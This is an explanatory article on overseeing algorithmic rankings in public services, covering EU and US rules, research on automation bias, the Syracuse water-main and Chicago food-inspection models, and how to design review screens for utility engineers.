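Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The level of oversight required depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and where the deployer uses it.

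Article 26 requires a utility that deploys the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The utility must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Where the utility controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

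Neither article sets a minimum review time per item or a limit on how often staff may agree with the system. But if an engineer may reject any rank and has only a few seconds to review each one, the utility would have trouble showing that it had given her the support Article 26 requires.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include water and energy supply. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. According to the amendment, the delay is due to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The amendment also softens the separate duty to train staff.

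Systems already in use before the relevant date have more time, but they come under the duties if their design changes significantly after it. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A utility that buys a ranking system in 2026 and expects to use it for ten years should therefore require the Article 14 features in the purchase contract. None of these delays affects Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

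### Rules in the United States

Americans have no general federal right like the one in Article 22. For utility customers, the closest protection comes from a 1978 Supreme Court ruling about the city-owned utility in Memphis. The Court held that before cutting off customers, the utility had to tell them how to dispute a bill and let them take the dispute to an employee with the power to correct mistakes. The ruling protects customers who, under state law, can lose service only for a good reason. A utility that uses software to decide which accounts to disconnect first still needs such an employee, who needs enough information to find mistakes.

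The White House budget office's memorandum of April 2025 is more specific about AI, but it binds only federal agencies. It applies when an AI output is the principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the operators, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. If the system doesn't meet these conditions, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. A city water department could adopt the same requirements voluntarily.

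New York State's LOADinG Act became law in December 2024 and applies to state agencies, so it doesn't cover New York City's fire, health or child-protection departments. The bill the legislature first passed allowed automated decisions that materially affect people's rights, welfare or safety only with continuing, meaningful human review, and it required regular impact assessments. Legislators amended the law in early 2025, giving more weight to a public inventory of AI systems and to disclosure of tools used in hiring. Many summaries still describe the original bill, so an agency should check its duties in the current text.

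Many American cities can therefore write most of their own rules on oversight. Article 26 is a decent model for a local policy even where it has no legal force, because it gives duties to the employer as well as the reviewer.

### Guidance for operators

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published four principles for AI in operational technology, the computers and equipment that control physical processes such as pumping. The principles are to understand AI and its particular risks, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in safety and security. The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety and advise against leaving safety decisions to language models. They also want operators to be able to carry on if the AI fails.

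This guidance mostly doesn't cover a ranking that only reads old maintenance records. It becomes relevant when the ranking takes live data from pumps or sends instructions back to them. The agencies prefer designs that send the necessary data out of the control network without giving the AI system ongoing access to that network. For a pipe ranking, a nightly one-way export of pressure readings would usually be enough. The utility could then keep supplying water even if the whole ranking system failed.

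Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, published guidance on ethical AI use in May 2025. It covers governance, risk assessment and staff skills, and suggests matching the amount of oversight to the risk. The guidance adds no legal duties, but energy companies must still comply with their license conditions and safety law. If a network company follows a bad ranking and leaves a dangerous cable in service, it can't use the software's ranking as a defense.

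### Ben Green's objection

Most of these rules assume that a person can tell when a system is wrong and will act on it. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people often can't. Of the 41 policies he surveyed from around the world, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff have discretion, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful".

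Green thinks the restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid, because a nominal approval may satisfy their wording. Discretion gives staff a real choice, but the studies he reviews suggest they often choose badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates. In London, police officers judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

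Under policies that call for meaningful input, reviewers should generally be free to disagree, understand the system and consider other information. Green found little evidence that meeting these conditions solves the problem. In some studies, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. The task itself is also difficult. A utility buys a ranking because it predicts pipe breaks better than the engineers do, then asks those engineers to pick out its bad predictions, which can be harder than making a prediction themselves.

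His second criticism is that human oversight can shift blame for a poor system onto the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen to use the system and the chief himself had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. A promise that staff make the final decision can protect a poor system in this way, by letting the vendor and managers take credit for its successes while the employee who signed the list is blamed for its failures.

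Green also sees a contradiction in how officials defend these tools. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a sentence partly because the judge would have given the same one without the defendant's risk score. But if a score never changes a decision, there is no reason to use it. A water utility makes the same mistake if it reassures its board that the engineers would have picked the same pipes without the software.

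He proposes that an agency justify a system in writing before using it, as an alternative to banning all government algorithms or letting them run unsupervised. The agency would have to show that the use is acceptable, that the system is accurate and fair enough for the stakes, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgment. If staff are to oversee the system, the agency would also need evidence that they can, from experiments first with ordinary volunteers and then with the people who do the job. It would keep monitoring afterwards.

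The public or an elected body would then review the report, and the agency couldn't use the system without approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. For a pipe ranking, the council would see the evidence on both the software and the engineers' review before the utility signed a contract.

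### How far the objection holds

Green's own article includes some evidence against his pessimism. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. He also cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm after making their own preliminary decision. So oversight can work in some settings, which is a good reason to test it in each one.

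Green's evidence also comes largely from courts, policing and experiments in which people judged a prediction. Public-works staff sometimes have a simpler job, because a supervisor who knows that a restaurant closed in March doesn't need to predict better than the software to take it off the route. His objection applies much more strongly to an engineer who moves a pipe down the list because the score "feels high" than to a supervisor who adds a missing fact. A public body could reasonably set different rules for these two kinds of override.

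Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied how people see a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes, then showed 223 participants scenarios in which either software alone or a person working with software made the decision. Participants considered the combination more able and more benevolent than the software alone. Those who saw the decision-maker as more able and honest tended to find the process fairer.

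Earlier comparisons had mixed results, and two found no significant difference between automated decisions and those with human involvement. Even if the newer result holds up, it answers only part of Green's argument. Residents have a legitimate interest in dealing with a person, especially when they can't switch to another water company or city hall. But the participants rated a description of a process, without seeing whether the human reviewer caught any mistakes. A reviewer who reassures residents but catches no mistakes gives them the false sense of security that Green warns about.

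A more practical objection to his proposal is that a utility with six engineers can't run two rounds of laboratory experiments before buying software, and a long approval process could leave it using a worse method in the meantime. But it could run a smaller test by giving two engineers the same 100 old cases, with the outcomes hidden, and comparing their choices with and without the ranking. A hundred cases are too few to detect small differences, but they may show that the engineers approve nearly everything or that their changes make the list worse. The board should see the results before it promises residents that staff will catch the system's mistakes.

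## Building a ranked list that staff can check

The order of a ranked list depends mostly on choices people make before any software runs. They choose the event to predict, the records to learn from, a scoring method, a value for the harm and the number of items the crews can reach. Ideally, someone then tests the list against what happened later. Staff can question each of these choices without following the software's calculations, if someone has recorded them.

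Syracuse, New York, has about 500 miles of water mains and some 200 breaks a year. In 2016 the city began working with data scientists from the University of Chicago to rank its riskiest blocks. *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk of and Prevent Water Main Breaks* (Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues, 2018) gives the design, the test results and the code. The work is old for AI, but current products may not be very different. BlueConduit, which supplies the ranking for the Suffolk County Water Authority on Long Island, makes its predictions with ordinary machine learning, without neural networks or generative models such as ChatGPT, according to its *Predictive Modeling for Water Mains*.

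### What the list predicts

The Syracuse team asked whether a main would break on a given city block within the next three years. They made predictions by block because the city replaces a main along a whole block at a time. The utility's digital map divided the mains into shorter pieces, some of which ended at arbitrary points. A ranking of those pieces would have been hard to turn into a work order. The three-year period matched the city's resources for replacing mains.

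How far ahead a model should predict depends on what staff will do with the prediction. BlueConduit offers predictions over several periods. A one-year prediction comes too late for a utility that needs three years to design a replacement and get permits, but it could show where to put a leak sensor this winter. Syracuse also used its scores to place sensors, which found leaks.

The word "break" was the weakest part of the question because the city's work orders give the same label to a crack from winter frost and the collapse of a whole street. A block that often has small leaks can therefore rank above one where a single failure would open a hole big enough for a car to fall into. An engineer who sees a high score should ask which kind of break is likely.

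### What the records leave out

The city's digital map gave the age, diameter and material of only 2% of the mains. To fill the gaps, an intern copied details by hand from field notebooks, some of them a century old. Where the installation date was missing, the team used the year the city first assessed a house on that block for property tax. They assumed that pipes from before 1920 were cast iron and those from after 1960 were ductile iron, and looked up the material of the ones in between. They then applied the details from one block to the whole street.

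These are sensible guesses, but crews may know better. If the city replaced a main in 1985 under houses from 1910, the model could treat the pipe as 75 years older than it is. A foreman who worked on that street could correct the record in a minute, but only if he can see that the date is a guess. The data therefore need a column showing whether each value came from a measurement, an old document or an assumption.

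Missing values can also be mistaken for real ones. A sample of the Syracuse output lists five blocks with a risk score and a road rating, so the city can replace a bad main before repaving a bad road. The ratings run from 1, for a dirt road, to 10, for new paving. The 400 block of Smith Street has a rating of 0, which probably means nobody had rated it. If a planner sorted the blocks by worst road, Smith Street would come first.

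### When the records describe the inspector

Unlike pipe records, inspection records depend partly on who did the inspecting, which caused a serious problem in Chicago. The city's health department has about three dozen inspectors for more than 16,000 food businesses. In 2015, city data scientists and outside partners built a model to put the riskiest routine inspections first. It predicted critical violations, the breaches of the food code most likely to make people ill. In a simulation covering two months of 2014, inspectors following the model's schedule would have found these violations an average of seven days earlier than they did under the real one.

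In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2022) reran the model on 16 periods of 60 days to see who benefited. To protect inspectors' identities, the city had sorted them into six groups by how often they reported critical violations, and the model used the group assigned to each visit as an input. The strictest group reported a critical violation in 41% of its inspections, and the most lenient in 2.5%. The model learned that a strict inspector is more likely to report a violation, which is true but is weak evidence about the kitchen. Its schedule put the strictest group's visits first and the most lenient group's last.

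To check whether the strict inspectors had inspected dirtier restaurants, Singh and colleagues looked at restaurants that more than one group had inspected. Strict inspectors tended to report more violations in the same restaurants, whichever group went first. This doesn't prove that the lenient inspectors missed anything, since an inspector may help an owner fix a problem on the spot instead of writing it up.

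The groups worked in different parts of the city, so some residents benefited more than others. In four of Chicago's nine regions, violations were found sooner than the new schedule's average. In two of the other five, finding them took at least ten days longer than that average. If the overall gain was about a week, people in those two regions were probably worse off than under the old schedule. The differences by race and income were small.

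Removing the inspector from the data shrank the gaps between inspector groups but didn't clearly shrink those between regions, probably because the remaining data still indicated who was likely to do the inspection. It worked better to give each inspector group its own list of visits and use the model only to sort within that list. The schedule lost some of its speed, but the differences between regions became much smaller.

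Sorting within lists is also more practical. The original simulation moved visits freely, as if the strictest inspectors could do nearly all their work in the first weeks. In a real department, those inspectors would then have little to do while their colleagues caught up. Some of the seven-day gain may therefore have been impossible to achieve.

A manager can check for this problem in an afternoon by counting how often each inspector reports a violation. If the rates differ as much as they did in Chicago, a restaurant's place on the list depends partly on its inspector. The same could happen with pipes if one depot logs every damp patch and another logs only leaks that close a road.

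### From records to a probability

Syracuse's model was a set of decision trees. A decision tree sorts blocks with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the main has broken in the past five years. The software builds one small tree, measures its errors, and adds another to correct some of them. The best version had 100 trees, each at most three questions deep, and combined their results into one score for each block.

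Staff can't trace a score through 100 trees, but they can check which records affect it most. In Syracuse these were mainly recent breaks on the same block, followed by the pipe's diameter and age. It makes sense that recent breaks matter, because crews usually repair a break by welding a piece of iron over the crack, which leaves the rest of the pipe as weak as before. The pipe's material affected the score surprisingly little, although the water department had long considered cast iron worse. But the team had worked out the material of many pipes from their installation dates, so the material records may have added little information beyond the dates. An engineer who knows this shouldn't conclude that material is unimportant.

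She can also check whether the scores work as probabilities. If the software gives 100 blocks a 20% chance of a break, about 20 of them should have one. Kumar and colleagues found that this held well for low scores, which most blocks had. The middle scores were slightly too high and the top scores were too low, though the top group had only six examples.

Staff who only want to know which block is most likely to break don't need accurate probabilities, because the order can be right even if every figure is twice as high as it should be. Accuracy matters once someone multiplies the probabilities by a cost.

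### Putting a price on failure

When risk is calculated as likelihood × consequence, changing only the estimated harm can reverse the order of two mains. In an invented example, main A has a 2% chance of failing this year and a failure would cost $500,000, so its risk is $10,000. Main B has a 10% chance of failing and a failure would cost $40,000, so its risk is $4,000. Main A comes first. But if a failure of main A would actually cost $150,000, its risk is only $3,000 and main B comes first, even though the predicted chances of failure are the same.

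It helps to work out where the order changes. Main A stays ahead as long as its consequence is above $200,000, because 2% of $200,000 is $4,000. An engineer may not know whether the right figure is $400,000 or $600,000, but for this comparison she only needs to know whether it could plausibly be below $200,000.

Suppose $150,000 of main A's consequence is for the repair, the road and the flooded basements, and the other $350,000 is the value someone put on a dialysis center losing its water. Invoices from past breaks can support the $150,000, but the $350,000 depends on how much the community is willing to spend to protect a few very sick people. Setting that value is a policy decision, so it belongs to staff and board members who answer to the public for it.

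In Suffolk, the authority uses the likelihood and consequence scores to help decide which mains to replace each year. Doug Carpluk, a distribution engineer there, told WSHU that staff can give more priority to mains near hospitals, schools, nursing homes, dialysis centers and pump stations. Agreeing on that list is easier than deciding how much extra priority each site should get, and whether a school should count as much in July as in January.

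The Suffolk County Water Authority's board is the obvious body to decide the weights. According to the authority's *Budgets for the Fiscal Year Ending May 31st 2026*, the board has five members appointed by the county legislature, holds all the authority's powers and sets its policy. The board can delegate to employees, but if it wants its engineers to set the weights, it should say so in a written decision. Otherwise, the vendor's default settings may become the county's policy because nobody changed them.

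Weights that look technical can reflect policy choices. If a utility measures the consequence of a break by property damage, a water main under expensive houses outranks an identical one under cheap houses. That may be right for an insurer, but a public utility would have trouble defending it at a town meeting. The utility would get a different order if it counted the people who would lose water or the hours they would be without it.

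Many utilities use points because dollar estimates seem too exact. The Virginia Tech dissertation by Vishwakarma (2025), *Risk-based Renewal Prioritization Models (RPM) for Potable Water Pipeline Infrastructure Systems*, scores likelihood and consequence from 0 to 5 each, counting economic, environmental and social effects as consequences. Points are easier to discuss in a meeting, but multiplying them can produce a different ranking from expected loss. Suppose a utility gives main A 1 point for likelihood and 4 for consequence, and main B 3 and 2. Main B ranks higher, 6 to 4, although its expected loss is less than half of main A's, because going from 2 to 4 points for consequence represents more than a tenfold increase in cost. Before multiplying points, a utility should write down what percentage each likelihood score represents and what dollar amount each consequence score represents.

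The probability and the cost in the formula also have to describe the same event. Syracuse's model predicts breaks of any size. If a planner multiplied its 10% by the cost of a street collapse, she would greatly exaggerate the risk, because few breaks cause a collapse. She needs to multiply the 10% by the average cost of a break, or the cost of a collapse by the chance of one.

One page is enough to record each weight, the reason for it, who approved it and when. An engineer can then rerun the list with each weight halved and doubled. Some segments will stay above the cut-off every time, and she can approve those fairly quickly. Others will move across it, and whether they make the cut-off depends on someone's judgment about the weights, so they deserve more of her time.

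### Who ends up below the cut-off

Syracuse can replace the mains on about 52 of its 5,263 blocks in three years, so the team tuned the model to get the top 52 right. Overall accuracy would have been a poor goal because only about 9% of blocks have a break in any three-year period. A model that predicted no breaks anywhere would be right 91% of the time but wouldn't help staff choose which mains to replace.

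In an invented example, a utility has 1,000 pipe segments, of which 100 have serious defects, and it can inspect 100 segments this year. If it chose them at random, it would expect to find 10 defects. The top 100 in its ranking contain 40, so inspecting those gives a hit rate of 40%, four times as good as chance, and finds 40% of all the defects. The other 60 defects are among the 900 segments below the cut-off, and the utility wouldn't know about them unless it also inspected some of those segments at random.

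Those 900 segments are rarely spread evenly across a city. Suppose the utility serves two districts, East and West, with 500 segments each, and inspects the top 100 segments on the list, 75 of which are in East. It then inspects 15% of East's segments and 5% of West's, so a segment in East is three times as likely to be inspected. If the council cuts the budget to 20 inspections, and 19 of the top 20 segments are in East, the rates fall to 3.8% and 0.2%. The gap has narrowed from 10 percentage points to 3.6, but a segment in East is now 19 times as likely to be inspected. A manager can truthfully report that the gap has shrunk, even though West now gets only one of the 20 inspections.

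*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyzes this effect mathematically for services to people, comparing two rules. Strict ranking serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, until the service runs out. Weighted shares give each category a fixed part of the supply. Under strict ranking, the percentage-point difference between two groups' chances of getting the service changes steadily as the supply shrinks, but the ratio between their chances can rise sharply when one group's chance gets close to zero. Under weighted shares, the ratio stays almost constant while supplies are short, because every category's chances fall in proportion.

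Agencies adopt prioritization to cope with scarcity, but it can produce its largest relative inequalities when scarcity is worst. This can happen even when the software is unbiased. Moon and Guha assume that everyone within a category has the same chance, and the groups still end up unequal because they are spread differently across the categories.

One example uses shelter data from a large North American city, where a rule might put families ahead of single adults for permanent housing. Refugee claimants in the shelters are more likely than other residents to be in families. If there is housing for only 5% of the shelter population, strict ranking gives it to about 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of everyone else. The difference is only about one percentage point, but it makes refugee claimants about 26% more likely than other residents to get housing. Giving families 70% of the housing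 and single adults 30% cuts that advantage to 13%.

This is a simplified model of one round of allocation, and the 70/30 split is arbitrary. A large ratio isn't always unfair. If East's pipes are a century old and West's are new, East should get most of the inspections, and perhaps nearly all of them when there are only 20. A large ratio is more worrying when the scores are unreliable, because a small error in the data can leave a district with almost no inspections. Chicago's model had a similar effect on neighborhoods with lenient inspectors. Sorting within each group's list worked much like a weighted share.

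Before deciding on a guaranteed share, a utility can estimate how many fewer defects it would find. Suppose it moves 20 of its 100 inspections from the lowest-ranked segments in the top 100, where 25% find a defect, to the best remaining segments in West, where 15% do. It would find two fewer defects that year. The council should see that figure so it can judge whether learning more about West's pipes is worth the loss. It should also see both the gap and the ratio whenever it cuts the inspection budget.

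### Testing the list on later years

A ranking will look better than it is if the test uses the same breaks the model learned from. The Syracuse team trained the model on records up to a certain date and tested it on the next three years, such as 2013 to 2015, then repeated this for several periods. Splitting the records at random would have made the test easier, because the model could have learned from a break in 2014 to "predict" one in 2012.

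They also compared the model with methods that need no machine learning:

| How to choose the 52 blocks | Hit rate | Blocks that broke, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8% | about 4 |
| Oldest pipes | 10% | about 5 |
| Most past breaks | 48% | about 25 |
| Syracuse model | 62% | 32 |

A clerk could have gotten 25 of the 52 blocks right by sorting them by past breaks in a spreadsheet, and the model got about seven more right over three years. A vendor would probably emphasize that the model was almost eight times as good as chance, but water utilities don't pick pipes at random. Choosing the oldest pipes, which many people would consider common sense, was hardly better than choosing at random.

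Even the seven blocks may be a little generous. The team tried many models and settings and reported the one that scored best, which was partly luck. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted factors, had a hit rate of 58%, or about two blocks fewer. For a list that staff have to question every day, a simpler model could be worth two blocks. (Boston has also compared simple and complex rankings, for its restaurant inspections.)

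The top 52 blocks included only 7% of those where a water main broke. Mains also broke on more than 400 other blocks, and the city would not have replaced those mains even if it had followed the ranking perfectly, mostly because it can replace so few. Residents should hear this before anyone tells them that AI will stop water main breaks.

After the tests, the team ranked the blocks for 2016 to 2018 and waited for the results. By the end of 2017, there had been 33 breaks on the top 52 blocks. This is encouraging, but one bad block can break four times, so 33 breaks doesn't mean that 33 of the 52 blocks broke. A utility reporting such results should count blocks and breaks separately.

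Few utilities seem to test their rankings this way. Vishwakarma found that current methods for choosing which pipes to renew are rarely tested rigorously against real failures and field inspections. A utility can write the test into its purchase contract. It gives the vendor the records up to 2022, and the vendor submits a ranking. The utility then compares that ranking with the breaks since 2022 and with its own list of past breaks.

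### Whether the ranking pays for itself

The Suffolk authority has 6,100 miles of mains and about 500 breaks a year, each costing $6,000 to $10,000 to repair. It is paying BlueConduit $135,000 for two years. Carpluk told WSHU that the system will pay for itself if it prevents 7 to 10 breaks in one year.

The arithmetic is about right for one year's share of the fee. Half of $135,000 is $67,500, enough for 7 repairs at the higher price or about 11 at the lower one. To cover the whole contract, the system has to prevent 14 to 23 breaks over the two years.

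Ten fewer breaks in a year would be hard to notice in the yearly total, because very cold weather can add more than 100 in just over a month. South Shore Press' *Suffolk County Water Authority News* reports that crews repaired 224 breaks between January 1 and early February 2025, compared with 101 in the same weeks of 2024.

The claim also leaves out the cost of digging up streets and replacing the mains. Southwest Metropolitan Water and Sanitation District's *Capital Projects and 10-Year Master Plan* (2025) proposes 27 water main replacements in Colorado for $18.9 million, or $700,000 each on average. Prices on Long Island will differ, but at that average, one replacement would cost as much as 70 to 117 of Suffolk's repairs.

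Leaving this out is defensible because the authority replaces old mains anyway. Its spending on capital projects of all kinds runs from about $90 million to $137 million a year, according to a budget report from the Suffolk County Water Authority (2026). If the replacement budget is the same with or without the software, the fee is tiny by comparison, and the question is whether the software helps staff make better choices about which mains to replace.

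The authority wasn't choosing badly before. It recently replaced about 2,400 feet of iron main on Cabot Road in West Babylon because the main had broken so often, according to South Shore Press' *SCWA Completes Water Main Upgrade*. In Syracuse, sorting blocks by past breaks had a hit rate of 48%, and the model correctly identified seven more blocks over three years. If each of those would have broken once, replacing them would avoid a little over two breaks a year. With similar results, Suffolk would have to replace about three times as many blocks as Syracuse to avoid seven breaks a year.

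That estimate is rough and probably too pessimistic. Bad mains often break more than once, a new main prevents breaks for decades, and the repair bill doesn't include flooded shops or a nursing home without water. The software could easily be worth $135,000. To find out, the authority could save two lists on the day the contract starts, BlueConduit's and one that ranks mains by their number of past breaks. Two years later, staff would take the mains that were near the top of only one list and hadn't yet been replaced, and count how many from each list had broken.

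## Showing the list to the person who decides

After a utility has tested its list, its engineers still have to check it on a screen, and the screen's design affects how well they do so. Unless the utility specifies that design, the vendor's designers will decide whether an engineer sees the score before or after forming her own view, how exact the score looks and which button is easiest to press.

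### When people improve on the software

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement most cities promise.

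The researchers measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The first result is encouraging for a city that is legally required to keep staff in charge, but the second suggests that staff review often makes decisions less accurate than the software's alone.

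The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same screen for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
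| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

An engineer may know what a crew saw in a trench last week, but she is unlikely to predict breaks better than the software. The screen should therefore direct her attention to facts the software may lack. Little direct evidence supports dividing the work this way. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain (g = 0.22) was not statistically significant.

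Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. But the experiments varied widely, so some explanations may still help with some tasks.

### Judging before seeing the score

An engineer who sees "91 out of 100" before opening the file may read everything in it as support for a high score. The utility can ask her to record her own judgment before showing her the score. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they accept a recommendation. In the research that *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews, such designs reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions.

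They don't remove the influence of the advice. In an experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment on their own, then saw the AI's advice and made another. The researchers calculated how far the experts moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The pathology experts gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. An engineer who gave the software's advice the same weight would raise her estimate of the chance of a break from 10% to about 20% after seeing the software's 30%. The experts moved towards the AI's assessment whether this made their own better or worse, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

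Judging first can also make people stubborn. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing a mock AI recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their diagnosis. According to earlier work cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their first judgment, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed. If the engineer's judgment is far from the software's, she should therefore go back to the records before she decides.

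The decision-maker's first judgment is also useful evidence, because if the file contains only the final decision, her manager can't tell whether she agreed with the software or copied it.

The list can reveal the software's scores before the person deciding has made her own judgment. If she reviews mains in rank order, or sees only those above the cut-off, she already knows the software rated them highly. To avoid this, the utility can list the mains in street order and include some from below the cut-off. Judging 40 mains before seeing their scores takes two hours at three minutes each, which is reasonable for a yearly replacement plan. A supervisor who approves 80 restaurant visits a day can't judge every visit before seeing its score, but she could do so for four chosen at random.

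### Ranks, bands and blank scores

An exact rank can make a trivial difference look important, as with ranks 211 and 212 earlier. Broad bands avoid this. For example, band A could contain mains with more than a 15% chance of breaking within three years, band B those with 5% to 15%, and band C the rest. But bands also hide real differences, since a main at 14.9% and one at 5.1% would both be in B. If B has 300 mains and there is money for 100, staff still need a way to choose among them.

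It seems best to show the band first, keep the exact score one click away and mark the mains that could fall on either side of the cut-off. To find these, the vendor can rebuild the model many times on slightly different samples of the records and note where each main ranks. If a main ranks anywhere from 25th to 90th and the budget covers 50, staff can't rely on the ranking to decide whether to replace it. The range doesn't reflect errors that all the samples share, such as wrong installation dates, so a main can have a narrow range and still be ranked in the wrong place.

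The probability is easier to check as a count, such as "about 12 of every 100 mains like this one break within three years". The utility should show that figure only if past scores have matched the actual number of breaks.

The software should give no score for some mains, such as those whose age and material are both guesses. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tests an AI that sometimes declines to give advice. The instructions describe this feature, but among participants who saw themselves as experts, reading about it made no clear difference to how often they accepted advice. Before they first saw the AI decline, their acceptance rate was 3.9 percentage points above the comparison group's, a gap that could easily be chance. A sentence in the manual about the software's limits may therefore have little effect on staff until they see a blank score.

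Mains without a score need their own list, with a person responsible for it. Otherwise, a spreadsheet could sort the blanks as zeros, as it could with the unrated road in Syracuse.

### Reasons, dates and missing facts

Explanations help when staff can check them quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it. An engineer can quickly check "Three breaks since 2019" if it links to each work order, but checking "Soil factor: +0.37" would mean rebuilding much of the model.

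Lists of the factors behind a score are popular with vendors and users, but the evidence for them is mixed. *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic* (Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which such lists helped people understand what data a model used and made the AI seem more useful. In another study, data scientists who didn't know the data well relied too much on misleading explanations. Some experts got more from knowing that the system had been rigorously tested for their kind of work. A short line such as "32 of the top 52 blocks broke in the last test" may therefore be more useful than a chart of factors.

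Sivaraman and colleagues also built a dashboard that showed the predicted risk of drug overdose by area, and discussed it with 11 officials from three Pennsylvania health departments. The model was trained on the prescription records of more than 5 million patients. Prescription opioids were a main cause of overdose deaths in the state when the model was built, but a growing share of deaths has since involved fentanyl and drug mixtures that prescription records are less likely to capture. The officials were open to the idea but worried that the model and its data might not match local conditions.

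A pipe ranking can go out of date in the same way, for example after the utility raises the water pressure in one district. The screen should show the date of the newest record next to the score and list anything that has happened since. It should also distinguish "no leaks" from "no leak records before 2004".

### The accept button

If the screen opens with "accept" already selected, a manager can't tell whether someone approved an item or just wasn't paying attention. A safer screen starts with nothing selected and offers three buttons of the same size: accept, change, and get more information. Accepting and changing should take similar effort. If an engineer has to write a reason for an override but can accept with one click, she will tend to accept when she is tired. She could instead pick a short reason from a list in both cases. A button that approves many items at once should work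 only for the low-consequence items that a manager may sign off as a group.

The utility could also ask the supervisor why the ranking might be wrong before she accepts it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which requiring people to consider this reduced overreliance more than standard explanations did. But people often found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome, and a supervisor who has to answer the same question 80 times a day will probably start answering without thinking.

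Prompts don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs did especially badly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A utility should use such prompts sparingly, on items with serious consequences or those near the cut-off, and check whether they change any decisions.

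More time may help as much as a better prompt. In a study that *What's the Difference?* cites, people who had 25 seconds per decision disagreed with the AI's wrong predictions more often than people who had 10. The supervisor in the earlier example has 15 seconds per stop, which is closer to the group with less time.

### A screen for one water main

The invented example below combines these choices for one block of pipe. The engineer sees the first six fields and records her judgment before seeing the rest.

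| Field | What the screen shows | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Elm Street, 400 block; repaving due in 2028 | The utility may save money by digging before the repaving |
| Pipe | 8-inch cast iron; installed 1931 (estimated from the age of the houses) | She can see that the date is a guess |
| Breaks | Three since 2019, each linked to its work order | She can check the cause and size of each break |
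| If it fails | 140 homes and a nursing home lose water; no second supply | She can see who would be affected |
| Missing facts | Pipe wall never inspected; no leak records before 2004 | An inspection may be the best next step |
| First judgment | High, medium or low, with a few words of explanation | Her view is on file before she sees the score |
| Estimate | Band B: about 12 in 100 such mains break within three years | She can compare it with her own judgment |
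| Place in the list | 46th, plausibly 25th to 90th; the budget covers 50 | The main could be on either side of the cut-off |
| Main reasons | Three recent breaks; age | Each reason links to the record behind it |
| Data date | Records through June 30, 2026; one leak report since | She knows what the score leaves out |
| Effect of the weights | Falls to 71st if the nursing home counts half as much | A policy choice affects the result |
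| Decision | Accept, change or get more information; nothing selected | She has to make a choice |
| Decision-maker | Her name and the date | The utility knows who decided |

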